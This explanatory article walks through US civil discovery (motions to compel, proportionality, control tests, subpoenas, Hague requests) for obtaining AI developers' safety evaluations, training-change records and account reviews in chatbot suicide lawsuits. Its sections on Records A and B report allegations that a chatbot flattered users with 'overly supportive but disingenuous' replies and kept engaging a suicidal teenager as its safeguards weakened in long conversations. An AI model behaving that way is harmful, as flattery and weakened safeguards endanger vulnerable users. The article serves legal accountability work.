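# Court-ordered production of safety testing records from AI developers: what a motion to compel can and cannot secure

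## What civil discovery is and what safety records an AI developer keeps

In a civil lawsuit in the United States, discovery is the stage in which each side can demand evidence from the other and from outsiders. If someone who receives a proper demand does not hand over the evidence, the party who wants it can file a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order them to do so. These motions are important in suits against companies that build AI chatbots because most of the evidence that could prove or disprove the claims is in the companies' own files, including safety test results, records of training decisions, and reviews of particular users' accounts.

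The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, brought one such suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, contains only allegations, but it gives a fair idea of what plaintiffs in these cases need to find.

Suppose that another family sues another developer over the death of a user. Their lawyers want three things:

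- Record A: the results of a self-harm evaluation that the developer ran before release, using conversations of many turns instead of single questions.
- Record B: the record of a training change that made the model more agreeable.
- Record C: the company's internal review of the user's account after its software flagged it.

### From complaint to trial

The family starts by filing a complaint, which gives their account of what happened and their legal claims. The developer answers, or asks the judge to dismiss claims that would fail even if every alleged fact were true. Discovery usually comes next, though it can begin while that request is pending. After discovery closes, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Any remaining claims go to trial unless the parties settle, as most do.

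Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, ordinarily requires the lawyers in a federal case to hold a planning conference before either side seeks any discovery. Within 14 days after the conference, each side must make initial disclosures without waiting for a request. A party need only disclose the documents it may use to support its own case, so a developer can withhold a damaging test result until the family requests it.

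The main tool here is the request for production, a written demand under Rule 34 that one party sends another for documents, data or things. The family can also send up to 25 written questions, called interrogatories, which the developer must answer under oath. It can take up to ten depositions, which are sessions of sworn oral questioning, each limited to one day of seven hours. A company that is deposed must choose someone to testify on its behalf about the topics the family lists. People and firms outside the suit, such as a contractor who ran safety tests, get a subpoena instead. The developer has the same tools and may well use them to ask for the user's medical history and messages to friends.

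These powers exist only during a lawsuit. Journalists, safety researchers and families who have not sued cannot serve a request for production. Rule 27 makes a narrow exception for someone who expects to be in a lawsuit, cannot yet bring it, and needs to preserve a witness's testimony. If a family does sue, a dismissal or settlement ends its right to more documents.

The family can request only information relevant to the claims and defenses in the case, so a ruling on the claims can narrow what it may ask for. One dispute is whether a chatbot is a product, since product liability law does not ordinarily apply to services. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida over another young user's suicide, the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the allegations concerned specific design features. OpenAI, which faces twelve coordinated cases in San Francisco, calls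 ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings there, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A California judge accepted a similar argument from Meta in 2023 and dismissed a negligent design claim about Facebook. If the family lost its design claims that way, record B would lose most of its legal relevance, even if the public wanted to read it.

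### Relevance and proportionality

Rule 26(b)(1) is the federal definition of what a party may obtain. The material must be nonprivileged, meaning that no legal right to withhold it applies (the usual one protects confidential legal advice). It must be relevant to any party's claim or defense. And it must be proportional to the needs of the case, which the judge assesses by six factors:

- how important the issues at stake are
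- the amount of money in controversy
- each side's relative access to the information
- each side's resources
- how much the evidence would help to resolve the issues
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit

The material need not be admissible at trial. An internal email full of hearsay is still discoverable.

Several of these factors favor the family. The case concerns a death, and the developer has nearly all of the information and far more money. Records A and C are small and central to the dispute. The family's case for Record B depends on the scope of its request. A few memos about why the company changed the training are easy to produce, but a request that included the training data could cover an enormous volume of text, most of it irrelevant to how agreeable the model is, and that burden would count against the family.

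The six-factor wording dates from 2015. Further amendments to Rule 26 took effect on December 1, 2025, as U.S. Courts announced, but did not change that wording. The committee's notes on the 2015 change are in the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. The committee wrote that when one side has very little information and the other has vast amounts, the burden of responding often lies heavier on the side that has more, "and properly so." It did not intend to let anyone refuse a request with a boilerplate objection about proportionality, and it expected the responding party ordinarily to pay the costs of responding.

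Under the same notes, a defendant's wealth does not justify unlimited requests, and a party who calls a request important should be able to explain how the information bears on the issues. But the committee confirmed that "other incidents of the same type, or involving the same product" can be relevant if the request is suitably focused, so the family may be able to ask about other users in similar danger as well as their own relative.

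California's definition is wider than the federal one. Under section 2017.010 (FindLaw, *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*, 2025), the material need only be relevant to "the subject matter involved in the pending action," and it qualifies if it appears reasonably calculated to lead to admissible evidence. The federal committee deleted both standards from its rule in 2015. Section 2017.010 doesn't list six factors as the federal rule does, but section 2017.020 requires courts to limit discovery on grounds that include burden and expense, as Micheli explained in *Scope of Civil Discovery* (2026).

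The Supreme Court of California's decision in *Williams v. Super. Ct* (2017) shows how far the state's approach can reach. A shop worker suing over missed breaks asked for the contact details of his employer's roughly 16,500 hourly workers in California. The trial judge granted the request for the worker's own store but refused it for about 130 others. The high court reversed, holding that judges should generally resolve doubts about relevance in favor of discovery and prefer partial denials to outright ones. The dispute was about interrogatories, which need no advance justification, whereas a party who moves to compel documents in California must also set out specific facts showing good cause.

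### Who decides

Two judges often share a federal case. The district judge rules on motions that could end the case and presides at trial. Discovery disputes usually go to a magistrate judge, whom the district judges appoint for a fixed term. A party has 14 days to object to the magistrate judge's discovery order. The district judge will change the order only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law, so for most purposes the family has to persuade the magistrate judge.

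In California, a superior court judge decides discovery motions, and in a complex or coordinated case one judge usually handles everything before trial. The losing side can ask a higher court to step in before trial, as the worker in *Williams* did, but that court reviews the order only for abuse of discretion. The Supreme Court of California described that discretion as wide, though it does not extend to misreading the law.

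### The safety records and what they could prove

There are three kinds of useful records. Training records cover how a model was made: its data, settings, reward design, saved versions and decisions to make changes. Evaluation records come from testing the model, and incident records are made after a harmful or unintended event. Developers rarely publish retention schedules for these records, and team names differ, so the table shows a typical pattern for a large developer. A particular company may differ on any line.

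| File | Who usually makes it | How long it tends to last |
|---|---|---|
| **Training record** | | |
| Training examples and ratings of preferred answers | Data and post-training teams | Long, because later models reuse them |
| Reward design and run settings | Post-training researchers | Long, if they sit in the code repository |
| Saved model versions | Training engineers | Released versions for years; intermediate ones often briefly, because they take up so much storage |
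| Memos, launch reviews and chat threads about a change | Research, product and policy staff | Memos for years; chat messages until automatic deletion |
| **Evaluation record** | | |
| Test prompts and grading instructions | Safety evaluation team or outside testers | Long, because testers reuse them |
| Full outputs and item-by-item scores | The same team's software | Uncertain; a rerun may overwrite them |
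| Summary reports and slides | Evaluation leads, for the release decision | Years |
| **Incident record** | | |
| Automated flags and risk scores | Moderation software | Often short, on an automatic schedule |
| Account review notes | Trust-and-safety reviewers | As long as the support ticket |
| Investigation report | Engineers, policy staff and lawyers | Years |

No federal discovery rule sets a general retention period. Rule 37(e) concerns electronic information that a party should have preserved because it was in litigation or anticipated litigation. A developer can therefore lawfully delete a checkpoint or a set of test outputs before it has reason to expect a suit.

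How the family can use these files depends on the law governing its claims. According to Edelson PC, a design is defective under California law if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A manufacturer must also warn of dangers that were known or scientifically knowable when it distributed the product. A negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

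#### Record A: the self-harm evaluation

Developers publish a small part of the evaluation record in a system card, which describes a model's tests and results. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included scores for GPT-4o, the older model that Adam Raine used. GPT-4o had a 100 percent success rate on single questions in the self-harm instructions category, but the rate fell to 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns. The law firm Edelson PC infers from these scores that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated questions.

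They may be right, but the two percentages cannot prove it. The longer test may have used harder prompts as well as more turns, so conversation length may explain only part of the drop. A score published in 2025 also doesn't show what anyone knew when GPT-4o came out in May 2024. OpenAI wrote in a blog post of August 26, 2025 that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, but that phrase does not give a date. Edelson PC pleads that the company either found the weakness in testing before release or learned of it in the following months.

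Record A could settle that question for the developer the family is suing. The family's lawyers would want the dated runs, the prompts, the full transcripts, the grading instructions and the names of those who received the results. A poor score in long conversations is evidence of defect, because people use the product for long conversations. If decision-makers saw the score before release, it is also evidence of knowledge, and a company that knew and told users nothing is exposed to a failure-to-warn claim. A good score would help the developer. If nobody ran such a test, the family can argue that a careful company would have.

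#### Record B: the training change

An expert could look through ordinary software for the line of code that caused a behavior, but chatbots don't work that way. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that nobody knows at a precise level why a generative model makes the choices it does, and the National Law Review quotes him to illustrate a difficulty for design defect claims. This difficulty makes the training record more valuable. If no line of code makes the model flatter people, the best evidence of the cause is what the developer rewarded in training and how the model behaved before and after that training.

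Published documents show only part of a developer's safety record. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public statement of how its models should behave. Edelson PC alleges that the May 2024 version replaced a rule to refuse outright on self-harm with an instruction that ChatGPT should not "change or quit the conversation," and that a February 2025 revision took self-harm off the list of disallowed content. Readers can compare the versions but cannot learn from them who proposed the changes, what objections colleagues raised, or how the new wording affected training. OpenAI has also said that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous," without publishing the internal records behind that statement.

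For the family, record B is mainly evidence of a defect. The model before the change is an obvious candidate for a safer design that the company could have kept, and a jury can weigh that when it compares risks with benefits. A memo in which staff predicted harm to vulnerable users would help show that the company knew of the danger. But a more agreeable model is not necessarily more dangerous, so the family also needs test results on self-harm conversations for the model before and after the change.

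Commentators expect plaintiffs to seek this material. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists internal safety evaluations, red-teaming records (from deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), product roadmap communications and documentation of known risks as likely targets. It also reads the allegation of "sycophantic design" as a sign that plaintiffs are confident of finding proof that OpenAI knew of the problem. That reading seems too strong, since lawyers often allege knowledge before they have seen any internal documents.

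#### Record C: the account review

System cards describe models, so they will not cover an individual user's account. In the Raine case, the law firm Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90 percent confidence, and that no safety device ended the conversations, notified his parents or required redirection to human help. The firm also alleges that the last image he uploaded scored 0 percent for self-harm risk.

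Counts like these do not show whether a person ever looked at the conversations. Record C would, because it contains the time of each alert, the reviewer's notes, the company policy that applied and the action that followed. If a reviewer read the conversations and took no action, the family has evidence that the company knew about this user, and perhaps that it consciously disregarded safety, which the Raines' lawyers allege under California's punitive damages statute. If nobody received the alerts, the record is instead evidence about the design of the safety system. Record C is weaker evidence about how the model treats users in general, and on failure to warn it helps mostly by showing what the company had learned by a particular date.

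### From request to sanctions

Government agencies can reach some of these files through reporting laws, but the family has to take the following route.

1. The parties hold their planning conference. In federal court the family can deliver its requests for production earlier, more than 21 days after serving the summons and complaint, but the rules treat them as served at the first conference.
2. The family serves its requests. Each must describe what it seeks with reasonable particularity, meaning exactly enough for the developer to identify it. The requests reach documents in the developer's possession, custody or control, which can include some that other people hold.
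3. The developer responds in writing, ordinarily within 30 days. It must give specific reasons for any objection and state whether it is withholding anything on that ground. If it claims privilege, or the related protection for work product (material prepared for litigation), it must describe what it holds back well enough for the family to assess the claim.
4. The two sides meet and confer, which means that they try in good faith to settle the dispute themselves. The developer may offer documents under a protective order, a court order that limits discovery or restricts who may see and use the material.
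5. The family files its motion to compel. Under federal Rule 37 it must certify that it conferred or tried to, and the judge must treat an evasive or incomplete response as a failure to respond. In California the motion ordinarily comes with a separate statement, a document that sets out each disputed request, the response and the reasons to compel more.
6. The judge grants the motion, denies it or splits it. In federal court the losing side must usually pay the other's reasonable expenses, including attorney's fees, unless its position was substantially justified or an award would be unjust. After a split decision the judge may divide the cost.
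7. If the developer disobeys the order, the family asks for sanctions. A federal judge can take the disputed facts as established, bar the developer from contesting them, hold it in contempt or enter a default judgment. For lost electronic information, the judge can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavorable only after finding that the developer intended to deprive the family of its use.

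## Finding out who holds the records

Under Rule 34(a)(1), a request for production reaches only documents in the developer's "possession, custody, or control." Possession and custody cover files on the developer's own computers or in its storage. Control is harder to determine because it extends to files that somebody else keeps but the developer can get. For anything outside the developer's control, the family needs a subpoena and perhaps a separate motion in another court.

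The question of who holds safety records comes up often because developers give some of the work to outside firms, which write test conversations, rate answers and review flagged accounts. Staff also move between companies, and some take documents with them.

The family can learn a lot about who holds the records before it files any motion. It can raise the question at the planning conference, send interrogatories about which firms and systems handled the evaluation, and request the developer's contracts with those firms. It can also depose the company under Rule 30(b)(6), which requires the developer to prepare its chosen witness to testify to what the company knows. Judges do enforce this requirement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes an order from the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York.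 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found that OpenAI's witness "was not sufficiently or properly prepared," and that the objections and his answers had frustrated a fair examination of the company. If the developer's witness answers "I don't know" when asked where the test transcripts are, the family can cite that order when it asks for another session.

### Two tests of control

The federal circuits, regional appeals courts whose decisions bind the trial courts below them, disagree about what control means. The Sedona Conference (2024), a legal research group that publishes guidance on electronic evidence, sorts them mainly into those that ask whether a party has a legal right to the document and those that ask whether it has the practical ability to get it.

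The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, uses the legal right test. In its leading case, *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), the court defined control as "the legal right to obtain documents upon demand." It refused to make the American member of an accounting network produce the Swiss member's files. The American firm might have obtained the files by asking, but the Swiss firm could have refused without breaching any contract. The party seeking the documents has to prove control, as the court noted in *Seifi v. Mercedes-Benz USA*. According to ABA Litigation News (2020), federal courts in the Third, Fifth, Sixth, Seventh, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits also use the legal right test, so it would ordinarily apply in Texas and Florida too.

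Courts in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, apply the practical ability test. They ask whether the developer could in practice get the document, even if no contract entitles it to. This is much better for the family, but it means a judge can order a company to produce something that a third party is free to withhold. In an earlier commentary, The Sedona Conference pointed out that under this test a company may have to produce files held by current or former employees even where it has no legal right to demand them. The legal right test has the opposite weakness, since a company can keep awkward records out of reach by signing a contract that leaves them with someone else.

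Some courts that use the legal right test also require a party without control to tell the requester who does have the document. California imposes a comparable duty on parties who say they cannot comply. Its statute on requests for production also uses the words "possession, custody, or control." Superior court judges may find federal decisions persuasive, but *Citric Acid* does not bind them.

Suppose that an outside firm ran the self-harm evaluation in record A. It sent the developer a 20-page report and kept the raw results, meaning the full conversations and the score for each one. Under the legal right test, the judge would start with the contract:

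- If the developer owns the results or can have them on request, it has control and must produce them.
- If the contract promises only the final report, the developer probably lacks control of the rest, even if the firm would happily send it.
- If the contract does not cover the point, the family can look at how the two companies behaved.

*Absent Plaintiff's Control of Emails in Employees' Personal Accounts, Court Denies Motion* (eDiscovery Law, 2015) describes a dispute partly over a car dealership's customer database, which an outside vendor maintained. The court found that the dealership controlled the data because the vendor had already produced some of it at the dealership's request. An email showing that an AI developer asked its evaluator for a few transcripts and received them the same afternoon would be similar evidence of control.

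Under the practical ability test, that email might be enough by itself, regardless of the contract's terms, because a paying client can usually get its test data.

The developer may control a record under either test even if it has never asked for a copy. In *In re Legato Systems, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a defendant had not requested a transcript, and the court quoted the principle that a party "need not have actual possession of documents to be deemed in control."

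A close business relationship may not be enough in the Ninth Circuit, though. In *M.G. v. Bodum USA*, the plaintiff sought records from the foreign affiliates of an American kitchenware company, pointing to weekly reporting, a shared route for complaints and the affiliates' involvement in litigation. The court denied the motion because none of this gave the American company a right to demand the documents. Some trial judges in the circuit have taken a broader approach, but when the university cited one of their decisions in *Genentech, Inc. v. Trustees of the University of Pennsylvania* (2011), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that this approach "does not square with Ninth Circuit precedent." A family in federal court there should ask for the evaluator's contract early and have a subpoena ready in case the contract gives the developer no right to demand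 the records.

### Employees' messages and executives' accounts

Some of the frankest discussion of a safety test may be in messages employees sent from their own accounts. In its copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times sought such messages, including direct messages on X. OpenAI replied that it had no control over them because section 980 of California's Labor Code bars employers from requesting access to employees' social media accounts.

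Judge Wang rejected the argument in an order quoted by SDNY Blog. She read section 980 as barring employers from demanding continued access to personal accounts, such as by collecting passwords, as a condition of employment. She wrote that it does not stop OpenAI from asking its employees for messages they sent for work and then producing them. Otherwise, she reasoned, California companies could "permanently hide otherwise discoverable messages" by sending them through personal accounts. No earlier case had considered whether the statute could block such discovery in federal court.

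Her reading of section 980 is useful to the family in any court, but the result may not carry over to California. OpenAI may ask an employee for a message, but that does not mean the employee must hand it over. In the car dealership case, which applied the Ninth Circuit's test, many employees had used personal email for business because the dealership had not given everyone a work account. The court still denied the motion for those emails because the dealership did not control them. If a safety researcher at the developer discussed record A on a personal account and refuses to share the messages, the family may have to subpoena the researcher.

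Executives who run several companies raise a similar problem. In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI wanted emails from his other businesses. In July 2025 a federal magistrate judge in California ruled that the emails were not held by third parties and that Musk had to produce them, as Mealey's reported in *Musk's Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (2025).

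The issue was harder in a second suit. X Corp. and xAI, both Musk companies, sued Apple and OpenAI in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas over the deal that put ChatGPT on the iPhone. OpenAI asked for a search of Musk's accounts at Tesla and SpaceX, neither of which was a party. On May 13, 2026, Magistrate Judge Hal Ray granted the request in *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al* (2026). He relied on the California ruling and found that Musk controls his business accounts at Tesla and SpaceX.

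That reasoning has a gap, because Musk himself was the plaintiff in California, but in Texas the plaintiffs were his companies, and a company does not automatically control whatever its chief executive controls. X Corp. objected on this ground, writing that "Mr. Musk is not a plaintiff in this action," according to MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026).

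District Judge Mark Pittman nevertheless upheld the order on June 2. AppleInsider's *Elon Musk's SpaceX, Tesla email accounts must be handed over* notes that he relied on how Musk had used the accounts. His reasoning is stronger than the magistrate judge's. He wrote that X and xAI have a right to documents when their chief executive does company business through outside accounts, whether or not the accounts are personal. He also had an example in xAI's finance chief, who had sent the company's financial updates to Musk's SpaceX address, as 9to5Mac reported in *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails*.

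One such email could do the same for the family. If a produced document shows that the developer's head of research used an account at another company to discuss the evaluation, the family has a specific reason to ask for that account. Without an example, the request will look like a guess.

Courts can sometimes compel production of private papers too. In March 2026 Judge Wang granted a motion to compel production of a journal kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the journal had come to light in Musk's lawsuit, but plaintiffs in a different case obtained the order. Public filings in other suits against the same developer are therefore worth reading.

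### Choosing custodians

A developer's lawyers do not search all the files it controls. The two sides usually agree on a list of custodians (the people whose email, chats and documents the developer will search), along with search terms and shared data sources. A relevant record in the developer's control may never turn up because nobody searched the right person's files.

Judge Ray set out the usual approach in his May 2026 order. The responding party generally chooses the custodians, because it knows who is likely to have the material. A party that wants to add someone must show that the person's documents are relevant, and a court may add someone who has "unique relevant evidence not already produced." For a senior executive, it helps to show that he or she was a key decision-maker.

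X and xAI asked to add two Apple executives as custodians. The judge agreed to Craig Federighi, the senior vice president of software engineering, because he had probably been a key decision-maker on Apple's software and might have unique evidence about the integration of ChatGPT. The judge refused to add Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, because X and xAI had not explained what Cook was likely to have beyond what Apple had already produced and what Federighi's files would supply. The judge also refused their request for another custodian to cover competition in the smartphone industry generally, because the subject went well beyond the case.

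The family should therefore start with the people who did the work. For record A, these might be the engineer who ran the evaluation, the manager who received the results, and the executive who approved the release. A request for the chief executive's files is more likely to succeed after one of their emails shows that the chief executive overruled them.

X and xAI also tried to add Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) until he left for Anthropic in 2024. Their lawyers raised his name at a hearing on January 21, 2026. Neither side had addressed the request in writing, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas gave OpenAI until January 29 to file a brief. OpenAI argued that Leike had worked on a separate project and had nothing to do with the Apple deal.

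The court denied the request. 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI* quotes the decision, which found that his documents did not appear relevant or proportional, and were at most minimally relevant, given his "lack of involvement in the Apple AI implementation" and the timing of his departure.

This outcome was a loss for people who hoped to learn about OpenAI's safety work, but it does little harm to a family suing over a death. X and xAI had brought an antitrust case, and a safety researcher's files have little to do with who supplies the iPhone's chatbot. Those files could be central to a claim that a company released a chatbot without adequate testing. If the researcher left before the developer trained the model in question, the family would have to show that his earlier warnings concerned the same weakness. His departure alone would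 not prevent production, since a company can search a former employee's mailbox as long as the mailbox still exists.

### Subpoenas to outsiders

Under Rule 45, a lawyer in the case can issue a subpoena for a nonparty's documents without first asking the judge, but must notify the other parties before serving it. Like a party, the nonparty has a duty to produce what is in its possession, custody or control.

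Whether the family needs a subpoena depends on who the outsider is and what it has.

**Contract testers** may have raw results that the developer never received. They are the most likely targets if their contract gives the developer no right to the data.

**Data labelers** are people who rate or write answers that developers use in training. For record B, the developer should already have the finished ratings and the instructions for raters. The labeling firm may have more, such as raters' complaints that the instructions rewarded flattery.

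**Cloud hosts** store the developer's files, but the developer can ordinarily retrieve its own data, so the family should ask the developer. A subpoena to the host would take longer, and federal privacy law can stop a host from releasing the contents of users' chats.

**Former staff** may have notes, messages or copies of documents. If an employment agreement required them to return company files, the family can argue that the developer has a legal right to demand those files back. Subpoenaing the former staff is more direct.

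The dispute over the "Brockman memo" in *Musk v. Altman* shows that a former employee can have records that seemed to be lost. The memo was about Greg Brockman, and OpenAI's board reviewed it before firing Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Outsiders knew only that it was "self-deleting," which suggested that no copy survived. Musk's lawyers subpoenaed Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, and learned at his deposition that the memo was available.

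Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Sutskever to produce the Brockman memo in October 2025. The judge found the memo relevant and said Musk's side "had no basis to know that it was available in discovery" before the deposition, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025). Sutskever objected that the memo was confidential and outside the agreed scope of his subpoena, and said he had offered to let the lawyers review it under strict confidentiality. District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order on October 31, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025).

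Musk's lawyers had asked the court to hold Sutskever in contempt. Judge Hixson declined because his order had set no firm deadline, then set one of November 5, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*. A family that wins an order against a former employee should make sure it includes a deadline. The family should also ask every former employee it deposes what they kept, even if the company says the document is gone.

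A judge unfamiliar with the case may have to decide a dispute over a subpoena. A person or firm outside the lawsuit has up to 14 days after being served to object in writing, or less if the subpoena sets an earlier date for compliance. The family must then file its motion to compel in the federal district where the subpoena requires compliance, which must be within 100 miles of where the person lives, works or regularly does business in person. A family suing in San Francisco that wants test records from a Boston firm would probably have to file in Massachusetts. The judge there can transfer the motion to San Francisco if the firm consents or the circumstances are exceptional.

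Outsiders also get more protection than parties. The family must avoid imposing undue burden or expense on them, and the court must quash or modify a subpoena that does so. If the court orders production over an outsider's objection, it must protect the outsider from significant expense, so a small nonprofit evaluator could ask the family to pay for a search.

In a California state case, the superior court handles disputes with nonparties in California. To get records from the Boston firm, the family would need a subpoena issued under Massachusetts procedure, and a Massachusetts state judge would normally rule on any objection.

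### Government testers at home and abroad

Governments also test AI models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has done so under agreements with developers. The family could subpoena the center, but federal agencies have their own rules about responding. Lawyers call them *Touhy* rules, after a 1951 case in which the Supreme Court held that an FBI agent was not in contempt for following the Attorney General's orders not to produce records. The rules generally bar employees from producing documents or testifying without the agency's approval, and the agency may want a written explanation of what the family needs and why.

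If the agency refuses, some federal courts review the refusal under the ordinary discovery rules. Others ask only whether it was arbitrary or unlawful, which is harder for the family to prove. A state judge ordinarily cannot enforce a subpoena against a federal agency, so a family suing in San Francisco Superior Court would have to start a separate federal case to challenge the refusal.

Records held by foreign institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, are even harder to obtain by court order. A US statute, quoted in the petition in *In re Grand Jury Subpoena*, makes a foreign state generally "immune from the jurisdiction of the courts of the United States." The statute has exceptions, but testing a model for safety does not clearly fall within any of them.

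Individual officials can have immunity too, even after they leave government. In a suit by the family of a suicide bombing victim, the plaintiffs served a subpoena on a former Israeli security official while he was visiting Washington. He had told them he was inclined to testify if Israel allowed it. Israel moved to quash the subpoena in Washington, where the deposition was due to take place, and the court there transferred the motion to New York, where the main lawsuit was pending. In *Wultz v. Bank of China Ltd*, Scheindlin (2014) granted the motion, holding that the immunity belonged to Israel, so the official's willingness did not matter, and that it covered what he had done and learned in his official role. A former employee of a foreign AI institute who now works in California could raise the same immunity about tests they ran for the government.

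The usual alternative is the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which an American court sends a letter of request to the authorities of another country. Article 23 lets countries refuse requests for "pre-trial discovery of documents." The United Kingdom's declaration under that article, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, rules out requests that would make someone state what relevant documents they have, as well as requests for anything other than "particular documents" specified in the letter. A request for "all documents concerning self-harm testing" would therefore be refused, though a request for "the March 3 evaluation report on model X" might be accepted.

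UK courts carry out foreign requests for evidence under the UK Parliament's *Evidence (Proceedings in Other Jurisdictions) Act 1975* (1975). Under section 9(4), the Act does not let them make orders that bind the Crown or its servants. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the family could ask it to cooperate, but a British court probably could not compel it to. The family has a better chance with a private evaluator in London, if it can name the report it wants.

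X and xAI found out how strictly other countries can read these requests. 9to5Mac reported that the Texas court issued a letter to South Korea for them, seeking documents from Kakao, which runs a popular app there. *Korea rejects Elon Musk's motion in dispute against Apple* (Milan, 2026) reports that Korea refused in January 2026. Singapore then rejected four more requests. Its Attorney-General's Chambers considered antitrust claims to be outside the treaty and complained that two of the company names did not match the business registry. It also said the requests for whole categories of documents appeared to be part of a "fishing expedition," as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Singapore court denies xAI's requests for documents in lawsuit against Apple*. A wrongful death suit should avoid the antitrust objection, but the other two complaints would apply to any careless request.

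Some countries may become more flexible. *The Special Commission on Documentary Evidence under the Evidence Convention* (Letters Blogatory, 2024) reports that in 2024 a commission of the treaty's member states called Article 23 a continuing "source of misunderstanding". The commission concluded that the article was meant to stop requests made merely to find out what documents the other side has, and endorsed the British wording as a better statement of that purpose. Germany accepts specific requests to parties but still opposes requests to non-parties, according to the same piece. An independent evaluator would be a non-party.

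The form of the request can also cause problems. A commission is a document that authorizes someone to take testimony. The Singapore High Court (2023) found one from a California court ambiguous, partly because it contained no words of request. A family in California should use one of the treaty's model letters.

The developer's own copy is therefore very valuable. If a government institute sent the developer its results, the copy is in the developer's possession and the family can request it in the ordinary way. Orrick's *FSIA Does Not Exempt US Bank from Subpoena for Production of Records* (2017) describes a comparable case, in which Nigeria's central bank tried to block a subpoena to JP Morgan for information about accounts that the central bank allegedly held there. The court refused to extend a foreign state's immunity to a private American bank merely because the subpoena concerned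 what might be a foreign agency. If the developer promised the institute confidentiality, that promise does not by itself defeat a request, and a protective order can limit who sees the results.

### Tracing the three records

The search for custodians assumes that people write documents and keep them. Record A may not have come about that way. Suppose that a contractor wrote scripts for simulated users in distress. At the developer, an AI agent (software that carries out a series of tasks with little supervision) ran the scripts overnight on the unreleased model. Another company's model graded the conversations, reviewers at a second contractor checked some of the grades, and the agent wrote a summary in a shared document that a dozen employees later edited. The pieces could be in six places:

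| Part of record A | Where it may be | How the family could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts for the simulated users | First contractor's files, with a copy in the developer's code repository | Request to the developer |
| The model's replies | Developer's cloud storage | Request to the developer |
| Automatic grades | Grading company's servers, with a copy sent back to the developer | Request to the developer for the copy; subpoena for anything else |
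| Reviewers' notes on the grades | Second contractor's workspace | Request if the developer has control; otherwise a subpoena |
| The agent's log of what it ran | Temporary storage, which may delete it within days | Early request to the developer |
| Summary and its earlier versions | Shared document | Request that names the document or folder |

These records may exist even if no employee saved them. The person in charge of the evaluation might have only a link to the summary, so a search of their mailbox would miss the conversations, which are the best evidence. The file records might list a software account as the author. The developer's lawyers could honestly search the files of every agreed custodian and still produce almost nothing.

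Rule 34 does not limit requests to individual people's files, so the family can also ask for searches of shared sources such as the evaluation database, the code repository, the agent's logs and the shared workspace. The family should ask the company's witness whether each run has an identification number, since that number may be the only way to match a conversation with its grade and the reviewer's note. The legal tests for control are less helpful, because in the Ninth Circuit the family must show control of each outside firm's records separately, under contracts that may all differ. Missing records can also make the rest much less useful, since an expert can learn little from a table of grades without seeing the conversations.

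It is easier to tell who holds Record B. The reward design, run settings and launch memos should be in the developer's own systems, and the people who proposed and approved the change are natural custodians. The Federighi ruling supports adding the executive in charge of the model's training as a custodian. But the decision may have been made in chats, some on personal accounts, and the employees who objected may have left. If so, the family may need both a search of those employees' old mailboxes and subpoenas to them personally.

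For record C, the developer probably has the automatic flags on the user's account. It may not have the human review, because companies often hire outside firms to moderate content, and the reviewer's notes could be in that firm's ticketing system. Contracts for such work often entitle the client to the case files, which would give the developer control under either test. If a foreign affiliate did the review, the developer could answer, as the American company did in *Bodum*, that it has no right to demand the affiliate's files. When Apple sought Samsung's records in another case, Samsung's American arm similarly said that only the Korean parent had them. Apple then made a more tailored request under the Hague Convention, 9to5Mac reported. The family would be in a stronger position than Apple if the American developer had received the reviewer's decision and acted on it, because the developer's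 own files would then contain at least the decision.

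## Describing records that the requester has never seen

Once the family knows which companies probably hold the records, it has to describe the records well enough for the developer to find them. Rule 34(b)(1)(A), reproduced in Crushendo's *Rule 34*, requires a request to "describe with reasonable particularity each item or category of items." California's very similar rule, section 2031.030(c)(1), reproduced in Public.Law's *CA Civ Proc Code Section 2031.030*, lets the family describe each item specifically or ask for a group of items by "reasonably particularizing each category."

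The family can request a document without knowing its title. The Sedona Conference's *Primer on Crafting eDiscovery Requests with "Reasonable Particularity"* (2022) traces that federal phrase to early Supreme Court cases about subpoenas. In *Brown v. United States* (1928), the Court upheld a demand for all letters and telegrams between specified parties on eighteen broad topics, because the subpoena gave the topics and a time period. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Court had rejected a subpoena that gave neither.

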